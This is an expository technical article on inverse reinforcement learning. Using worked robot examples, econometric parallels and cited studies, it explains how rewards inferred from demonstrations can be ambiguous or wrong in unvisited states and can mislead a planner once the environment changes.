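# Reward errors exposed when inferred rewards are optimized in new environments

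## Inferring a reward and copying a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from examples of behaviour that serves it. It is a branch of imitation learning, which trains a robot or a program on demonstrations by an expert, usually a person. Engineers use demonstrations when a task, such as walking or driving, is easier to show than to specify. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that writing a reward function is not trivial even for inserting a peg into a hole using only camera images.

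The learner often has to act in an environment that differs from the demonstrator's. For example, a robot trained in a simulator has to work in a real building, or a car trained on dry roads has to drive on ice. Demonstrations can test an inferred reward only at states that the demonstrator visited or could have visited, so the reward may be wrong elsewhere. An agent that plans with it in the new environment may head for states where the reward is wrong, and may even prefer them because of the error.

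### States, rewards and visits

Most work on the subject describes a task as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions taken one step at a time. The *state* s describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a forecast of what comes next. The *action* a is what the agent does in that state. The *dynamics* P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a separate distribution gives the probability of each start state. The *reward* r(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action, though in simple examples it depends on the state alone. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

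An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Many papers multiply the reward at step t by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Setting γ = 1 gives the plain sum. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Planning means computing such a policy from a reward and known dynamics, while reinforcement learning finds one by trial and error when the dynamics are unknown. Here, "planning" refers to both, because a wrong reward causes much the same problems in either case.

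The *occupancy* of a policy is how often the agent visits each state, or each pair of state and action, when it follows that policy in a given environment. With discounting, later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. As Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the expected return is the sum of each pair's reward multiplied by its occupancy. An error in the reward at some state therefore has no effect on the expected return as long as the occupancy there is zero, and has a larger effect the more often the agent goes there.

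Occupancy depends on both the policy and the dynamics. For example, a driver who turns left at every junction covers different streets in different towns. The *support* of the demonstrations is the set of states, or state-action pairs, that they cover. A policy that stays within the support in one environment may leave it in another.

### Two ways to use a demonstration

The first way is to copy the expert by behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy on pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the objective as choosing the policy π that maximises the average log-likelihood, log π(a | s), over the demonstrated pairs. The method needs neither a reward nor a model of the dynamics, and the learner never has to act during training.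 However, its mistakes can build up once it acts for itself and strays from the demonstrated states.

In IRL followed by planning, the learner first fits a reward function to the demonstrations and then computes a policy that does well under that reward. The true reward, which the demonstrator acts on, is r, and the inferred reward is r̂. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the first stage as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

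Real demonstrators are not always optimal, so a method needs some assumption about how behaviour relates to reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call this assumption the model of behaviour and work with three common ones. In the simplest, the demonstrator follows an optimal policy. In the other two, the demonstrator either maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, or chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the best return still obtainable after it. Under all three, many rewards fit the same demonstrations equally well.

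*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, illustrates the difference between the two approaches with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and is given some of an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which is no help at a junction the expert never reached. An IRL method might learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. The robot can look for such roads anywhere in the city, including on routes the expert never drove.

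### The maximum-entropy objective

Much of the work on reward inference builds on *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). In its model, the demonstrator maximises return plus entropy, a measure of how random a choice is, so better actions are more likely than worse ones but no action is impossible. The method can therefore treat a human error in a demonstration as an unlikely choice and does not have to find a reward that makes it optimal.

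When the dynamics are deterministic, the model makes the probability of a trajectory from a given start proportional to the exponential of its return. If one route has a return 1 higher than another, the demonstrator is about 2.7 times as likely to take it, and if the difference is 2, about 7.4 times as likely. With random dynamics, the same formula would imply that the demonstrator has some control over chance outcomes. A refinement called maximum *causal* entropy fixes this by counting only the randomness of the actions.

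In words, the objective is to find the reward under which the demonstrations score as well as possible compared with the best that any policy could score, where a policy's score is its expected return plus its entropy. As a formula (without discounting):

r̂ = arg max over r of { E_demo[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − max over π of ( E_π[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] + H(π) ) }

The first term is the average return of the demonstrations under a candidate reward r. In the second, π ranges over all policies in the environment of the demonstrations, and H(π) is the causal entropy, the expected sum of −log π(aₜ | sₜ) along a trajectory. A candidate that assigns high reward to everything makes both terms large, because other policies can also get high returns. Since the second term is subtracted, a candidate scores well only if it rewards what the demonstrator did more than what else was possible in that environment.

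Gleave and Toyer show that the quantity in braces is, apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the model. Fitting the reward is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation. Ho and Ermon write the same objective in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

The usual algorithm starts with a guess at the reward and computes the policy that maximises return plus entropy under that guess. It then compares the policy's occupancy with the demonstrator's, raising the reward where the demonstrator's is higher and lowering it where the demonstrator's is lower. It repeats these steps with the new reward until the two occupancies agree closely enough.

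Ho and Ermon proved that if the method can choose any reward function, with no other constraint on the choice, then planning with the inferred reward (including the entropy bonus) reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy exactly. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's policy is fully known and that the agent plans under the same dynamics. In that one environment, a perfect inferred reward and a perfect copy of the policy therefore lead to the same behaviour, so there would be little point in inferring a reward first. The case for inferring one rests largely on how the agent behaves in other environments.

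### Moving to another environment

People expect a reward to carry over to new environments because it describes the demonstrator's goal, and a planner can work out how to reach that goal in each one. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The *source environment* is the one in which the demonstrator worked, and the *target environment* is the changed one in which the agent must act. In a typical transfer test, experimenters infer a reward in the source environment, freeze it, train a new policy on it in the target environment, and then score that policy by the true reward. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) reported that their inferred rewards remained effective under changed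 dynamics in such tests, and that their method greatly outperformed earlier ones. The experiments in *OPIRL* (2021), a later IRL method, followed their set-up.

The target environment can differ from the source in its start states or its dynamics. The agent may start from states where the demonstrator never started, or the same action may have a different effect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives examples of both. A robotics laboratory may vary the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, and a driving simulator may vary the condition of the road, which changes the dynamics. Changing the objects' initial positions changes the start state.

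The available routes may also change, for example when someone moves a wall or opens a door. This is formally a change in the dynamics, but *OPIRL* tests it separately as a change in the structure of the environment. The separate test makes sense because a new door can put the agent one step away from a state that no policy could reach before, whereas slippery ground mostly changes how often the agent visits states it could already reach.

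New kinds of objects are another case. Practical methods seldom store a separate reward for every state. They compute it from features, such as a road's speed limit or the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the simplest version uses a weighted sum. A new kind of object introduces feature values or combinations that never occurred in the demonstrations. The function still returns a reward for them, with no sign that it is less well supported than a reward based on many examples.

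Lazzati and Metelli also allow the target environment to add a constraint, such as a limit on some cost that the demonstrator did not have to respect. In all these cases, the true reward is assumed to stay the same, so the demonstrator would want the same things in the target environment and only the means of getting them would change. People's aims do sometimes shift with their surroundings, but without this assumption there would be no fixed r for the inferred reward to match.

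*Regret*, which some papers call suboptimality, measures failure. It is the true return of the best policy in the target environment minus the true return of the policy the agent uses there. Both returns use r, so the return that a planner predicts with r̂ is not part of the calculation.

### The storeroom example

As a small example, suppose a robot has to get from a start to a goal, either through a corridor of three cells or through a single storeroom cell. The robot collects each cell's reward as it enters, every move succeeds, there is no discounting, and the episode ends at the goal. Each corridor cell has a true reward of −1 to account for the time and power the robot uses. The goal is worth +10. The storeroom has a true reward of −10, say because the robot breaks some of the stock on its way through.

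In the source environment, the storeroom door is shut, so the agent can only move from the start into the corridor, and every demonstration follows the corridor to the goal. In the target environment, the door is open, so the agent can also move from the start into the storeroom. The start, the cells and the true rewards are the same in both environments.

Suppose an IRL method produces a reward that is exactly right for the corridor and the goal, and gives the storeroom −1, the same as any stretch of corridor. The last two columns of the table are occupancies, which are visit counts when there is no discounting.

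| Cell | True reward r | Inferred reward r̂ | Visits, corridor route | Visits, storeroom route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor cell 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor cell 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor cell 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Storeroom | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal | +10 | +10 | 1 | 1 |

Each route's return is the sum of rewards times visits. The corridor's true return is −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7, and the inferred reward gives the same total. For the storeroom route, the inferred reward gives −1 + 10 = 9, but the true return is −10 + 10 = 0.

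The wrong number does no harm while the door is shut. The robot has only one route, and the prediction for it is correct. No further demonstration in the source environment could reveal the error, because nobody can enter the storeroom. Once the door is open, a planner that compares 9 with 7 sends the robot through the storeroom, giving up a route worth 7 for one worth nothing. This happens even though the inferred reward fits every demonstration and is right in four cells out of five. How does a reward that agrees with all the evidence lead an agent to the one place where it is wrong, and what could prevent this?

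## What demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward

Suppose an observer knows the dynamics of the source environment and has watched the demonstrator long enough to know its exact policy in every state it visits. With no sampling error left, any remaining uncertainty about the reward comes from the inference problem itself. Some of it concerns states the demonstrator never visited, like the storeroom. The rest concerns states the demonstrator visited often, and this uncertainty does no harm until the dynamics change.

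### The feasible set

The *feasible set* contains every reward function that is consistent with the demonstrator's policy. Its definition depends on the model of behaviour. For a demonstrator who follows an optimal policy π_E, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define it as all rewards r for which

J(π_E; r) = max over π of J(π; r),

where J(π; r) is the expected return of policy π under r in the source environment. Earlier work, starting with Metelli and colleagues in 2021, had required the demonstrator's action to be the best one in every state, including states the demonstrator never enters. Lazzati and colleagues dropped that requirement, because behaviour in such states has no effect on the demonstrator's return. They proved that a reward belongs to the set exactly when the demonstrated actions are optimal in the states the demonstrator visits.

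Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write this condition as a set of linear constraints. A reward is feasible if there is some number v(s) for each state such that

r(s, a) ≤ v(s) − γ E_P[v(s′)] for every state and action,

with equality wherever the demonstrator takes action a in state s. Here E_P[v(s′)] is the average of v over the next states under the dynamics P, and v(s) plays the role of the best return obtainable from s. The inequality means that no action does better than v, and the equality means that the demonstrator's own actions do as well. In their setting, where the task never ends, a reward that is the same everywhere always passes, since it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only these constraints may return such a useless reward.

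For a demonstrator who maximises return plus entropy, the inequality becomes an equation. Let V(s) be the best score (return plus entropy) obtainable from s, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_P[V(s′)] the best score after taking action a there. This entropy-regularized demonstrator chooses a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + V(s) − γ E_P[V(s′)].

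The observer knows π_E and P but not V. Any choice of V, one number per state, gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour, and the feasible set consists of all these rewards. For example, a task with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 unknown reward values. The policy gives 300 independent equations, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 100 numbers remain free.

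An optimal demonstrator leaves the reward even less determined than an entropy-regularized one does, because an action it never takes could be worse than the chosen action by any amount. An entropy-regularized demonstrator sometimes takes worse actions, and how often it takes them indicates how much worse they are. Under both models the feasible set of rewards is unbounded, and Lazzati and Metelli stress that rewards in this set can lead to different policies in a new environment.

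### Visited, avoided and unreachable states

In a *visited* state, the constraints limit the differences between the return of the action the demonstrator took and the returns of the other available actions. They never fix the absolute size of a reward.

A state is *reachable but avoided* if the demonstrator could have gone there and did not. If the demonstrator is optimal, going there cannot have been worth more than what it did instead. This puts an upper bound, but no lower bound, on the value of going there, which includes any reward the demonstrator could have collected afterwards. It does not directly bound the state's own reward, because an optimal demonstrator might avoid a high-reward state if it could not leave to collect more reward elsewhere.

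An *unreachable* state is one that no policy can get to in the source environment. The constraints on the reachable states don't include its v(s), so the demonstrations are consistent with any reward there.

The storeroom was unreachable because its door was shut, and the robot had only one route. Every reward function was therefore feasible, including one that gave each corridor cell −100. The example assumed that the method got the rewards for the corridor and the goal right, but the demonstrations could not establish them.

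Now suppose that the door had been open during the demonstrations and the robot had still taken the corridor. Write x for the storeroom's reward and keep the other inferred rewards as they were. If the corridor was optimal, its return of 7 must be at least the storeroom route's return:

x + 10 ≤ 7, so x ≤ −3.

This rules out the mistaken −1. Both routes collect the goal's +10, so it doesn't affect the bound, which is the sum of the three corridor rewards. The demonstrations would therefore still contain no information about how much the goal is worth.

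Satisfying the bound would keep the robot out of the storeroom in that building, but might not elsewhere. A method that inferred −4 would satisfy it. In a building with a five-cell corridor, the corridor would return 5 and the storeroom route would appear to return 6, so the robot would go through the storeroom and get a true return of 0.

The bound also depends on how good the demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by requiring only that the demonstrated behaviour come within ε of the best return. In the storeroom, this changes the bound to x ≤ −3 + ε. If the robot's return might have been 2 below the best, the inferred −1 is feasible again.

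An entropy-regularized demonstrator would give much stronger evidence. With the door open, the true returns are 7 and 0, so the robot would take the corridor about 1,100 (e^7) times as often as the storeroom. An observer who knew that ratio exactly, along with the corridor's rewards, could infer the −10. Even a few demonstrations would be evidence against −1, because under that reward the robot would take the corridor only about 12% of the time, and the probability of three corridor runs in a row would be roughly 1 in 600. But measuring how bad the storeroom is would take thousands of runs, including a few in which the robot broke some stock.

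### When the results of untried actions are unknown

The bound of −3 relies on knowing where the door leads, which an observer who has only recordings may not know. *Offline Inverse RL* studies this situation, in which the learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot experiment. Even infinitely many recordings would not show the results of actions that nobody tried, and without those results the learner cannot calculate what the demonstrator passed up. Lazzati and colleagues prove that under such partial coverage no method can learn the feasible set.

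One approach replaces the true feasible set of rewards with two sets that can be learned. The smaller set contains the rewards that are feasible whatever the untried actions do. The larger set contains the rewards that are feasible for at least one possible result of those actions. The true feasible set contains the smaller set and is contained in the larger one.

In the storeroom example, suppose the door is open during the demonstrations but nobody has recorded what happens to a robot that uses it. The larger set then includes a storeroom reward of −1 again, since the door might lead nowhere. The smaller set is too strict and excludes even the true reward, because the door might lead straight to the goal. Using it would then return 10, and the corridor, which returns 7, would not be optimal.

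The smaller set has a further defect when the only recordings come from a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. Every reward in the set then gives that action at least as much immediate reward as any other. Such a reward cannot describe a driver who pays a toll now to save an hour later. The set always includes the reward that is 0 for the demonstrated action and −1 for everything else, which amounts to an instruction to copy the demonstrator. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL from such data comes close to behaviour cloning and inherits its limitations. If the result of even one untried action is known and differs from the result of the demonstrated one, the smaller set also includes rewards that give the untried action more immediate reward.

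Membership in the feasible set also doesn't measure how wrong an excluded reward is. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) replace membership with a score equal to the best return possible under a reward minus the demonstrator's return under it. A score of 0 means the reward is feasible. In their example, a person eats a muffin when cake and soup are also on offer. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup scores 0.01, while one that gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1 scores 1. Neither reward is feasible, but the first comes close to explaining the choice.

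The score is more practical than the feasible set in large environments. Learning the feasible set may require observing the demonstrator's action in every state, even when the dynamics and the reward are linear functions of known features. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates the score for a proposed reward without this requirement, if it can explore the environment.

With recordings alone, however, the score is no easier to learn than the feasible set. Their proof compares two environments in which the demonstrator's action leads to a state worth 0. The alternative action leads to that same state in one environment and to a state worth 1 in the other. The demonstrator never tries the alternative, so the recordings are identical, but the same reward scores 0 in one and 1 in the other. They therefore define a best and a worst score over all the dynamics that fit the recordings.

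Even an exact score applies only to the source environment. If the muffin reward assigned its 1 to soup instead of cake, its score would still be 0.01, but a planner would then choose soup. With the storeroom door shut, the mistaken reward r̂ has a perfect score of 0, but optimizing it gives the robot a regret of 7 once the door opens.

### Ambiguity at visited states

The equation for the entropy-regularized demonstrator left one number free for every state, however often the demonstrator went there. To see what this freedom can do, take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

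r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_P[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

This change is *potential shaping*. It adds the discounted potential of the next state to each step's reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. Each subtraction cancels, on average, what the previous step added, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, provided that the potential at the end is zero or discounting makes it negligible. The expected return of every policy from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies keep their ranking, with or without an entropy bonus.

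*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that two rewards produce the same behaviour in an entropy-regularized demonstrator exactly when they differ by potential shaping, ignoring any differences in states the demonstrator never visits. The result assumes fixed dynamics and a fixed distribution of start states. If the demonstrator is optimal instead, its behaviour leaves other ambiguities in the reward besides shaping.

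The cancellation relies on the dynamics P. Under the target dynamics P′, the added term splits into two parts:

γ E_P[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = { γ E_P′[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) } + γ (E_P − E_P′)[Φ(s′)].

The part in braces is potential shaping under P′ and is harmless. The remainder is the discounted difference between the average potential of the next state under the old dynamics and under the new. This error in the reward can change which policy is optimal. It arises because r̂(s, a) includes an average over next states under the old dynamics. An adjustment that depended on the state the agent reached, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), would cancel under any dynamics.

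The storeroom example does not show this problem, because the robot's moves always succeed and its rewards belong to the cells it enters. Consider instead a robot that has to deliver a parcel. From a junction, it can drive up a ramp to a platform or take a lift to an office. Handing over the parcel ends the task and is worth 4 on the platform and 3 in the office. The driving itself costs nothing, and there is no discounting. Now let Φ be 4 on the platform, 3 in the office and 0 everywhere else. Shaping moves the rewards for delivery forward to the junction:

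| Action | True reward r | Inferred reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Drive up the ramp | 0 | 4 |
| Take the lift | 0 | 3 |
| Hand over on the platform | 4 | 0 |
| Hand over in the office | 3 | 0 |
| Leave the parcel at the foot of the ramp | 0 | 0 |

In the source environment, the ramp is dry and always leads to the platform. Both rewards give the ramp route a return of 4 and the lift route a return of 3, so no demonstration could distinguish between them.

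In the target environment, the ramp is wet. Half the time the robot slides back to the foot, where it can only leave the parcel for zero reward. The ramp's true return falls to 2, which makes the lift the better choice. But r̂ still gives the ramp 4, because it rewards the delivery before the robot has made it. The robot therefore takes the ramp and has a regret of 1. The remainder in the formula is the average potential after choosing the ramp when it is dry, which is 4, minus the average when it is wet, which is 2. The difference of 2 is the amount by which r̂ overestimates the ramp's return.

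The storeroom error is a *reward extrapolation error*, a gap between the inferred and the true reward at a state the demonstrations do not cover. The ramp error is different because the only new state is the foot of the ramp, where the inferred reward is correct. The misleading numbers are for actions that an entropy-regularized demonstrator would have taken many times.

A reward inferred under one environment's dynamics carries over only to some other dynamics. Villin and colleagues describe these as dynamics under which demonstrations would leave much the same part of the reward undetermined. Demonstrations under a second, sufficiently different set of dynamics can remove this ambiguity.

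### Setting one action's reward to zero

A common way to get a single answer out of the feasible set is to *normalize* the reward, for example by setting the reward of one action, a₀, to zero in every state. In the source environment this is always possible. It takes a potential that satisfies

r(s, a₀) + γ E_P[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = 0 in every state,

where the average is over the states that follow a₀. The equation defines Φ(s) as the return from taking a₀ for ever, and when γ is below 1 it has exactly one solution. Every reward therefore has a shaped version that gives a₀ zero. Choosing that version affects no prediction in the source environment, and no demonstration there can contradict it.

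The choice can matter in the target environment because it adds the remainder γ(E_P − E_P′)[Φ(s′)], where Φ is now the return from always taking a₀. If the true reward for a₀ is zero in every state, Φ is zero and the remainder vanishes. It does not vanish for the delivery robot. An analyst who set the reward for handing over the parcel to zero, a seemingly harmless convention, would get the inferred reward that sends the robot up a wet ramp.

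Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this dependence explicit. They consider cases such as inferring a reward from drivers on a closed test track and using it to train a policy for city streets. In their analysis, the reward to transfer is defined only after they choose a normalization. They fix the average reward in each state under a given "anchor" policy, and setting one action's reward to zero is a special case.

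Hao and colleagues' main result is about sampling error. The usual procedure infers a reward first and then plans with it, so errors from the source pass directly into the plan. Solving the source and target problems together cancels this effect to first order. However, both procedures aim at the same normalized reward, and the paper's regret bounds are relative to it. If the true reward does not satisfy the normalization, more data may only bring the agent closer to the wrong policy.

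### The parallel problem in econometrics

Economists ran into the same difficulty with *dynamic discrete choice* models, which infer the payoffs of people or firms from sequences of choices between a few options, such as staying in a market or leaving it. Economists use these payoffs to predict *counterfactuals*, meaning what people or firms would do if a policy or another condition changed.

The standard form of these models has the same mathematics as maximum-entropy IRL. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain that both use the same recursive equation to link present choices to future opportunities. In economics, the randomness comes from influences on each choice that the analyst cannot see. Tran and colleagues caution that a reward that reproduces today's traffic may not credibly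 predict the effects of a toll or a road closure. They also find little evidence so far from actual interventions or from transfer between road networks.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, ask which predictions survive the ambiguity. They call a counterfactual identified if all the payoffs that fit the data predict the same behaviour in it. For changed dynamics, they restate a condition that two earlier papers had proved in 2014. Pick any action J as a reference, and for every other action a compute the matrix

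A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹,

where F_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a and I is the identity matrix. If only the dynamics change, the new behaviour is identified only when every A_a is the same before and after.

This is the shaping argument in matrix form. If the payoffs of J change, A_a gives the change to the payoffs of a that keeps behaviour the same. When A_a differs in the target environment, the two changes no longer cancel. This problem exists only because actions have later consequences. In a one-off choice, where γ is 0, A_a is always the identity matrix, so it cannot differ between environments.

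Removing an option is safer. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the counterfactual is then identified if the remaining options lead where they did before. When an option is added, the counterfactual is generally not identified unless the new option's payoffs and transitions are suitable combinations of those of existing options. In the storeroom example, shutting a door that was open during the demonstrations is safe, at least with an entropy-regularized demonstrator, who has tried every route, but opening a door that was shut is generally unsafe.

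Two of their applications show how much a normalization can matter. Both change payoffs rather than dynamics, but the predictions go wrong for a similar reason. One simulates a firm that can enter or leave a market. The data cannot separate the firm's entry costs, its fixed running costs and the scrap value it recovers on leaving, so analysts usually normalize by setting one of these to zero. Setting the running costs to zero makes the business look more profitable than it is, so the model needs high entry costs and high scrap values to explain why firms do not all enter and stay. The model still fits the observed choices perfectly. But when the analyst simulates a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, the inflated costs make the subsidy too large, and the model exaggerates how often firms enter and leave. Setting the scrap value to zero instead can even make the model predict an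 effect in the wrong direction.

The other application uses real data on whether American landowners plant crops. An earlier study had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices, which contain information about the long-run value of owning a field, and rejected that assumption. The original and corrected models agree on how land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns, because that counterfactual is identified. They disagree about the effects of an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertilizer, and some of their predictions have opposite signs. Checking the models against the original planting data would not have exposed the problem, since both fit those data.

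Some counterfactuals can be identified only by assuming a form for the payoffs. For example, an analyst may assume that a firm's profit depends in a known way on market demand, which the firm does not control. The firm's response to a change in demand volatility is then identified. A change in how the firm's own actions affect its situation still has to meet the matrix condition. Predictions that rely on such an assumption are reliable only if the assumed form is correct.

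Where no such assumption is credible, the analyst can report a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, starts from the finding that the data determine only a narrow set of counterfactuals exactly, and studies how tightly the data can still bound the others.

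## How fitting methods assign rewards to unvisited states

A feasible set can contain infinitely many rewards, but planning requires one that assigns a number to every state the planner might consider. Lazzati and Metelli note that many common methods pick a reward from the set arbitrarily and deploy the corresponding policy. The evidence doesn't settle this choice, so it depends on the method's starting values, features, neural network and course of training, each of which produces a recognisable kind of error.

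### Default weights

In the simplest maximum-entropy method, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r̂(s) = θ · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and θ holds their weights. The method adjusts each weight in the direction that makes the demonstrations more likely. The slope of the log-likelihood L is

∂L/∂θᵢ = (count of feature i in the demonstrations) − (count of feature i predicted by the current reward),

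where a count is the average total of the feature along a trajectory. Both terms come from the maximum-entropy objective. The demonstrations' return is the sum of weights times demonstrated counts, so it changes with θᵢ at the rate of the demonstrated count. The best score any policy could get changes at the rate of that best policy's own count.

If a feature is absent from both the demonstrations and the predictions, the slope is zero at every step and the weight stays at its starting value, which programmers usually set at or near 0. Many also add a small penalty on large weights, which pulls towards 0 any weight that the data do not constrain. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty when fitting rewards to ships' routes through the Canadian Arctic.

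If each cell in the storeroom example has its own feature, the storeroom's weight stays at 0 while the door is shut, because neither the demonstrator nor any predicted policy enters it. If the other inferred rewards are right, as the example assumes, the storeroom route appears to return 0 + 10 = 10 once the door opens, compared with 7 for the corridor. The default of 0 is therefore worse than the earlier mistaken value of −1, which gave the storeroom route a return of 9.

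Each corridor cell has a reward of −1, so a default of 0 gives the storeroom the highest reward of any floor in the building. The robot enters the storeroom under any default above −3. A cleaning robot that earned +1 for each corridor cell would stay out of the storeroom with a default of 0, since the corridor would return 13 and the storeroom route 10.

The default matters less for a state that the demonstrator could have entered, because the demonstrations then push its weight in the right direction. If the door was open during the demonstrations, a model with a storeroom weight of 0 predicts that the robot uses the storeroom about 95% of the time. No demonstration enters it, so fitting lowers the weight. At −3 the model still predicts that the robot uses it half the time. The slope never quite reaches zero, so the weight keeps falling until the penalty or the end of training stops it.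 The final value therefore still depends on the method.

### Features that occur together

When two features always occur together in the source environment, their counts are equal and so are their slopes. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, because every way of splitting that sum gives the same rewards there. If both weights start at 0, each ends up with half the sum. A penalty on squared weights also favours an even split, but a different starting point or penalty would divide the sum differently.

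Suppose a lamp hangs over the robot's goal and nowhere else. The fitted reward splits the goal's +10 into +5 for the goal marker and +5 for the lamp. If someone later hangs a second lamp in the storeroom, the storeroom's reward rises from 0 to 5, and the apparent return of the route through it rises from 10 to 15.

In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) attribute the failure of learned robot rewards in new environments to correlations of this kind. Their method uses a language model to infer the intent behind the demonstrations by contrasting preferred behaviour with other behaviour. It then matches each new state to a training state that is equivalent given that intent, and uses the reward learned there. In four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching states by how they looked or by the general meaning of their descriptions. The demonstrations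 still do not determine how to divide the reward between correlated features. That information comes from the language model, so the quality of the reward depends on how well the model infers what the person wanted.

### Extrapolation from resemblance

A neural network computes every state's reward from the same parameters instead of giving each state a separate weight. The slope for each parameter is still demonstrated minus predicted visits, but each visit is now weighted by how strongly the parameter affects that state's reward. An unvisited state contributes nothing to the slope, but its reward still changes when the shared parameters do. The storeroom might get a reward close to the corridor's because it has the same floor, or close to the goal's because it has the same shelves.

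In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate inferred rewards are in unvisited states. They simulated many agents with different preferences in the same environment, inferred a reward for each, and compared it with the agent's true reward in states that only other agents had visited. With 128 agents and 500 decisions from each, a method that treated every agent separately reached a correlation of 0.74 in a driving task, 0.39 in a navigation task and 0.18 in a simulated recommendation service. Some of these single-agent estimates rated worse unvisited states above better ones.

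The paper's own method assumes that all the agents' choices combine a few shared patterns, so one agent's behaviour is evidence about another's preferences. It raised the three correlations to 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78. The test does not cover states that no agent visited, where there is no behaviour to pool.

These errors reduced performance in a changed environment. In the recommendation task, the experimenters increasingly withheld each user's favourite genre, which pushed the new policies into states the user had seldom or never visited. For two single-agent methods, return fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional 0.1 of occupancy outside the support. The pooled method showed no clear decline.

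### Rewards fitted against recent policies

Many newer methods train a reward and a policy against each other. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced, a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the learner:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

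The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, where π is the learner's current policy. The learner therefore earns more reward by taking steps that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's. The function h is meant to absorb potential shaping, and after training the user keeps only g as the inferred reward.

The discriminator compares the demonstrations only with the learner's recent behavior. Early in training, the learner visits a wide range of states, and the discriminator lowers the reward there. Later, the learner stays close to the demonstrated states, so the reward elsewhere is no longer corrected, even though every update to the network can still change it. A new policy trained on the finished reward starts by visiting a wide range of states again, including those where the reward has not been corrected recently.

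In *EvIL* (2024), Sapora, Swamy and colleagues found that this can spoil a reward even in the source environment. They gave their algorithms 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated walking robots, inferred a reward, and trained a new policy on it from scratch with nothing else changed. The policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, ended with a negative true return. For Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, performance levelled off below the expert's.

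Sapora and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortcut that adversarial methods take to save computation. Classical methods solve the whole planning problem again each time they adjust the reward, so the final reward has to work for a planner starting from scratch. Adversarial methods only improve the existing policy a little between adjustments, so their final reward isn't guaranteed to work for such a planner.

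Their main fixes expose the discriminator to more varied behaviour. One keeps a buffer of all the learner's past trajectories, so that the discriminator continues to train on old mistakes. Another occasionally resets the learner to a random policy, so that it explores again. A third trains several learners and discriminators and averages the rewards. The table gives the correlation between the inferred and true rewards at the end of training.

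| Version | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| With a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| With the buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| With resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| With all repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| With all repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

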